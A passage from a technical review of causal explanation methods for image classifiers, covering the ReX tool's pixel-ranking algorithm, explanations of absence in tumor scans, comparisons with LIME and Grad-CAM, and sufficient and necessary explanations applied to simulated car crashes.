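The 2024 paper describes an algorithm for explaining absence as ongoing work. The algorithm appeared the following year as a tool called nito, which Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) tested on several medical datasets in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*. Nito computes a template in advance from the network and the dataset, then only projects it onto each new scan. According to the ReX documentation, the algorithm also uses ReX explanations. Because the template is computed from the dataset, nito draws on other patients' scans, as the problem seems to require, but a template made in advance is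 less like a radiologist's comments on one particular brain. The 2025 paper defines explanations of absence and discusses where the implementation departs from the theory. It covers solid tumors and treats absence in general images, such as "no cat", as a possible extension.

More recently, Chockler and others have turned to counterfactual images. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) call masking-based explanations "less insightful" for negative results. Their method starts from a scan labeled "no tumor" and finds the most similar scan labeled "tumor". It takes the pixel values that ReX identified as the explanation in the second scan and shifts a small rectangle of the first scan toward them step by step until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. They tested the method on 560 brain images and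 277 pictures of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labeled negative. With tight limits on how far the picture could change, the better of two versions succeeded on 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images, a higher rate than either of two methods based on generative models. With looser limits, the generative methods did better on skin but altered the pictures much more. The method still treats pixels as independent, and it addresses only the necessity half of the radiologist's account, which concerns what would have to be different.

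Another approach looks for a small region that is enough for a healthy label. *Med-CAM* (2026) describes a method that trains a small network for each image to find such a region, and shows results for one healthy and one tumor-containing MRI slice. On MRI, hiding everything else raised the classifier's average confidence from 75% to 93%. In a healthy slice, though, the visible region cannot rule out a tumor in the hidden part. That region may explain the label for the masked picture, but it would not satisfy Halpern's sufficiency clause across scans with tumors elsewhere.

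Ordinary photo classifiers also rely on absences. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) found that networks often contain neurons whose activation falls when a particular concept is present. A network can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout. Standard feature attribution misses this because it scores only what is in the picture. The researchers therefore compute scores for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where the other breed's snout can get a negative score.

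Chockler and Halpern overstated the gap when they wrote in 2024 that explanations of absence had "not been addressed up to now". Hesse and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Dhurandhar and others that explains outputs by what is missing, though its tests on images covered only black-and-white digits, where a missing stroke is a patch of black pixels.

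## How the ReX tool computes explanations and how far it follows the definition

Chockler was building explanation tools well before the 2024 paper. Sun, Chockler and colleagues introduced the first, DeepCover, in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019) and presented it at a conference in 2020. They borrowed a method from software debugging that ranks the parts of a faulty program by how often they run in failed and successful tests. DeepCover makes 2,000 copies of an image with random pixels masked and ranks the pixels by how the label changes across the copies. It then reveals pixels in that order until the original label returns. A 2021 paper, *Explanations for Occluded Images*, dealt with pictures of partly blocked objects. MultiReX, which looks for several explanations of one image, followed in 2023, and the journal paper on ReX came out in June 2026.

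Sun and colleagues wrote that they were "loosely adopting" Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation, and they left out causal models. ReX keeps DeepCover's final step but ranks the pixels by a measure from the theory of causation.

### How ReX ranks the pixels

ReX uses a simpler causal model than the 2024 paper. Each pixel variable has only two values, 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The output O is 1 if the network still gives the original label. A single-context explanation is a smallest set of pixels that makes O equal to 1 when one reveals only those pixels in a fully masked image. ReX searches for such a set as follows:

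1. It splits the image at random into four rectangles.
2. It queries the network on all 14 combinations of one, two or three visible rectangles, with the rest masked.
3. It gives each rectangle a *responsibility* score. This is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that contains the rectangle and has no superfluous member. If there is no such combination, the score is 0.
4. It splits the high-scoring rectangles into four again and repeats the process. It stops when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four score the same.
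5. It divides each piece's score equally among its pixels, and averages the results over 20 random starting splits.
6. It goes back to the fully masked image and reveals pixels from the highest score down until the original label returns.

Suppose a cat fills the left half of a picture, and the network needs both the top-left and the bottom-left rectangle to recognise it. Three of the 14 combinations keep the label, namely the two left rectangles alone and those two with either right one. Only the first has no unnecessary rectangle, and it contains two, so each left rectangle scores 1/2 and each right one scores 0. Masking either left rectangle would remove the label, so ReX keeps the bottom-left one visible while it splits the top-left one, and then does the reverse.

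This score differs from the usual notion of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives the usual formula as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this feature alters the output. With two parts of an image, the two notions give opposite results:

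| | Usual responsibility of each part | ReX's responsibility of each part |
|---|---|---|
| The network needs both parts | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either part is enough | 1/2 | 1 |

The usual notion rewards a part that the label cannot do without, while ReX's version rewards a part that can produce the label with little help. (The pseudocode in the 2026 paper counts masked parts, as the usual notion does, and so conflicts with the paper's own definition and its example of two parts that score 1/2 each.)

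Averaging matters because one random split gives a crude map. Chockler and colleagues show this with a photograph of a bus whose middle is hidden behind a person. After one round, the map shows only broad areas. After 100 rounds, the rear tire stands out, and it alone is enough for the label "bus". The front tire also has a peak, but the explanation ReX extracts there includes a sliver of the rear tire.

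MultiReX searches the same map for separate peaks. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a photograph that a network labels "tennis racket". Two of the sufficient regions contain part of the racket. A third contains part of the player's shorts, and the network is slightly more confident about that one. A tool that returned only the best-looking region could miss this fault. In a later version of the paper, which calls the tool MULTEX, about nine in ten of some 3,900 ImageNet pictures had at least two sufficient regions that shared no pixels. The share fell to just under half when the regions also had to reach 90% of the network's original confidence.

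### Why the search is approximate

To confirm that a set of pixels is a single-context explanation, one must check that it is sufficient and that no strict subset is. The first check takes one query, but the second can take a query for every strict subset, and a set of 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ of them. Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete. Roughly, a sufficient strict subset can quickly show that a set is not an explanation, but there is no known quick way to confirm every set that is one.

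In their proof, Chockler and Halpern turn a logical formula into a classifier with one pixel for each variable. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or all the pixels are on, but not both. The full set of pixels is then a smallest sufficient set exactly when no assignment of values makes the formula true. A fast test for explanations could therefore also be used to identify formulas that can never be true, and most computer scientists believe no fast test for this exists.

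ReX avoids the problem by not checking every subset. Each split needs at most 15 queries, and the number of splits grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. The number of starting splits is fixed, so the total number of queries also grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. In practice ReX makes far fewer queries than this bound allows, because by default it refines only the smallest combination that keeps the label. It took about six seconds per image in the 2026 tests.

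The resulting set is sufficient, because the last query confirms it, but it may not be minimal. A pixel that ReX reveals early can become unnecessary once later ones are visible. The search also assumes that the most important pixels lie in high-scoring rectangles, so it could miss an important pixel surrounded by unimportant ones.

### How ReX compares with other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks: ResNet50 and ConvNext, which are convolutional, and a vision transformer. (One of the eight ran only on ResNet50.) They used four datasets: ImageNet, two collections with human-drawn outlines of the objects, and ImageNet pictures with black patches added. The other tools rank pixels but do not extract sufficient sets, so the researchers applied ReX's final step to every ranking. The mean sizes on ImageNet, as a percentage of the image, include:

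| Tool | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE (random masks) | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP (a form of SHAP) | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX had the smallest average explanation size in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. But ReX is designed to find small explanations, whereas LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature contributes to the output. The table is therefore good evidence that ReX does what it was designed to do, but weaker evidence about whether its explanations are better.

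Results on other measures were more mixed. The insertion measure tracks how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels appear in rank order. ReX scored highest in seven of the 12 combinations and LIME in the other five, including all four with the vision transformer. On one of the collections with outlines, 64% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay inside the object, about twice the share for any other tool. On the other, Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX.

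The deletion measure removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a faster drop in confidence gives a better score. Tools that use the network's gradients did best on it. Chockler and colleagues argue that it is a poor test when an image has several explanations, because the label doesn't change until all of them are gone. Their example is a picture of a starfish with four separate sufficient regions, where even an accurate ranking gets a mediocre deletion score. The argument is sound for such pictures, and the MultiReX counts suggest that they are common.

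### One masked image or many

Chockler and Halpern say that the outputs of existing tools fit Halpern's definition when K contains the image and all its partial coverings. The sufficiency clause then requires a set of pixels to keep the label whichever other pixels are visible, but ReX tests the set only with all other pixels masked. The two requirements would be equivalent if revealing more of the original image could never lose the label, a property Kelly and Chockler call monotonicity.

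Their photograph of a ladybug shows that image classifiers lack this property. ResNet50 labels the whole picture "ladybug", and it gives the same label when all but a small set of pixels is masked. Revealing a few more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt. (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.) The small set is a valid single-context explanation, but it fails Halpern's sufficiency clause for this K, because K includes the covering that the network labels "eft". It may still be a partial explanation with β below 1. One could estimate β by revealing random parts of the rest of the picture and counting how often the label stays "ladybug".

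An earlier version of the ReX paper stated that the two definitions were equivalent and credited Chockler and Halpern with proving it. A later version of the MultiReX paper said the same. The 2026 journal paper drops the claim. It says that explanations over a set of contexts are "not suitable for our purposes", and that requiring a set of pixels to work whatever values the other pixels have gives less intuitive results on images.

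"Explaining Image Classifiers" proves that a single-context explanation corresponds to an actual cause in the fully masked image. If the network does not label that image "ladybug", revealing all the chosen pixels produces the label, but revealing only some of them does not. The masking of those pixels is therefore a but-for cause of the missing label. The proof is correct, but it explains why a blank image is not labeled "ladybug", while a user would normally ask why the photograph has that label.

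ReX therefore keeps the ideas of sufficiency and minimality from Halpern's definition but drops the necessity clause. It also does not account for what a particular user considers possible, since the background is always the same masked image. These simplifications let ReX test whether a set is sufficient with a single query, instead of one for every possible covering.

### Necessary and complete explanations

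Kelly and Chockler restore necessity as a separate notion. An explanation is necessary if removing it from the full photograph changes the label. Such an explanation is a but-for cause of the label in that photograph if masking is the only change allowed. Kelly and Chockler call a set *complete* if it is both sufficient and necessary and no strict subset is both.

With a monotonic classifier, every sufficient explanation would share at least one pixel with every necessary one. If they shared none, masking the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the classifier would have to both change the label and keep it. Real networks are not monotonic, so the two kinds of explanation can have no pixels in common.

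Kelly and Chockler also take confidence into account, since a network can give the right label with very little confidence. ResNet50 labels one picture "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set gets the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete set raises the confidence to 0.757, higher than for the whole picture, and masking that set changes the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, they had to add pixels that lower it, for a total of 82% of the image.

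The tests covered three networks and three datasets. Matching the original confidence took about 53% of the image on average with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. For ReX, that is roughly 13 times the size of a set sufficient for the label alone. ReX's advantage of giving smaller explanations therefore largely disappears when the explanation has to account for the network's confidence as well as its label.

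To find complete sets, they move down the pixel ranking and query two images at each step, one with only the top pixels visible and one with only those pixels masked. This tests many more coverings than ReX's final step, but still only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

The same paper connects causal explanations with logic-based ones. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Kelly and Chockler prove that when K contains every possible input, this is the same as a sufficient explanation in the many-context sense. This is expected, given the 2024 paper's result about independent pixels. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that can change the output while the rest stay fixed. If masking is the only possible change, it is the same as a necessary explanation of the original image.

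These results do not give ReX the stronger guarantees of logic-based methods. The equivalence with abductive explanations applies to the many-context definition, and the ladybug's pixels fail even the weaker test of partial coverings. However, logic-based methods need the classifier as an explicit function and are usually practical only if it is monotonic or linear, while ReX works on any network one can query.

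### Masked images and human readers

A picture with 95% of its pixels masked looks nothing like a normal photograph, so a network's response to it may reveal little about how the network classifies the original. The same objection applies to LIME, which greys out patches. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, acknowledge that nearly all the images ReX creates are unlike the training data, but reply that networks still label these images sensibly and that the pixels ReX finds almost always lie on or overlap the object a person would outline.

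Their own measurements show why the objection still matters. They ran ReX on 15 networks with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average sufficient set covered 5% of the image for one ConvNext network and 25% for one Inception network. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a network with small sets may be overfitted, and that one with large sets may cope badly with masked images. If so, the size of an explanation depends partly on how well the network handles masked images, not only on how much of the picture it uses. One could check this by changing what replaces the masked pixels. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow any replacement, including another photograph, although their experiments used a constant value of 0.

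Small sets may also mean little to people. For one ladybug photograph, ReX found a sufficient set that covers 0.03% of the image, which is about 15 pixels at a typical resolution of 224 by 224. Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid the word "explanation" for such sets because it is unclear how useful they would be to a human reader. In one of their examples, the best networks all label a grey fox "hyena", and none of the sufficient sets includes the black-tipped tail that a person would look for. This omission could help an engineer see why the networks are wrong, but only if the engineer already knows what is missing. Kelly and Chockler say they do not claim causal explanations are easier to interpret than other kinds.

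### Explaining a simulated car crash

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to simulated self-driving cars. It replaces pixels with obstacles on a track, each present or removed, and the label with the outcome of the drive. In the main example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore does not prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does. Engineers can use sufficient explanations to reproduce a failure and necessary ones to see how to avoid it.

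Their algorithm uses responsibility to decide which obstacles to remove first, and now bases the score on the smallest necessary set. They tested it in two simulators on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. In every setting, it found a necessary explanation with about 5% to 78% fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search. Yaacov and colleagues then moved only the obstacles in the necessary explanation to create a similar scene without the crash. In the harder simulator, this succeeded more often than either random changes or an earlier method called DeCaF. In the easier one, both this method and random changes always worked, but random changes usually altered the scene more. The objection to masking is much weaker here because a track with fewer obstacles is still an ordinary track.
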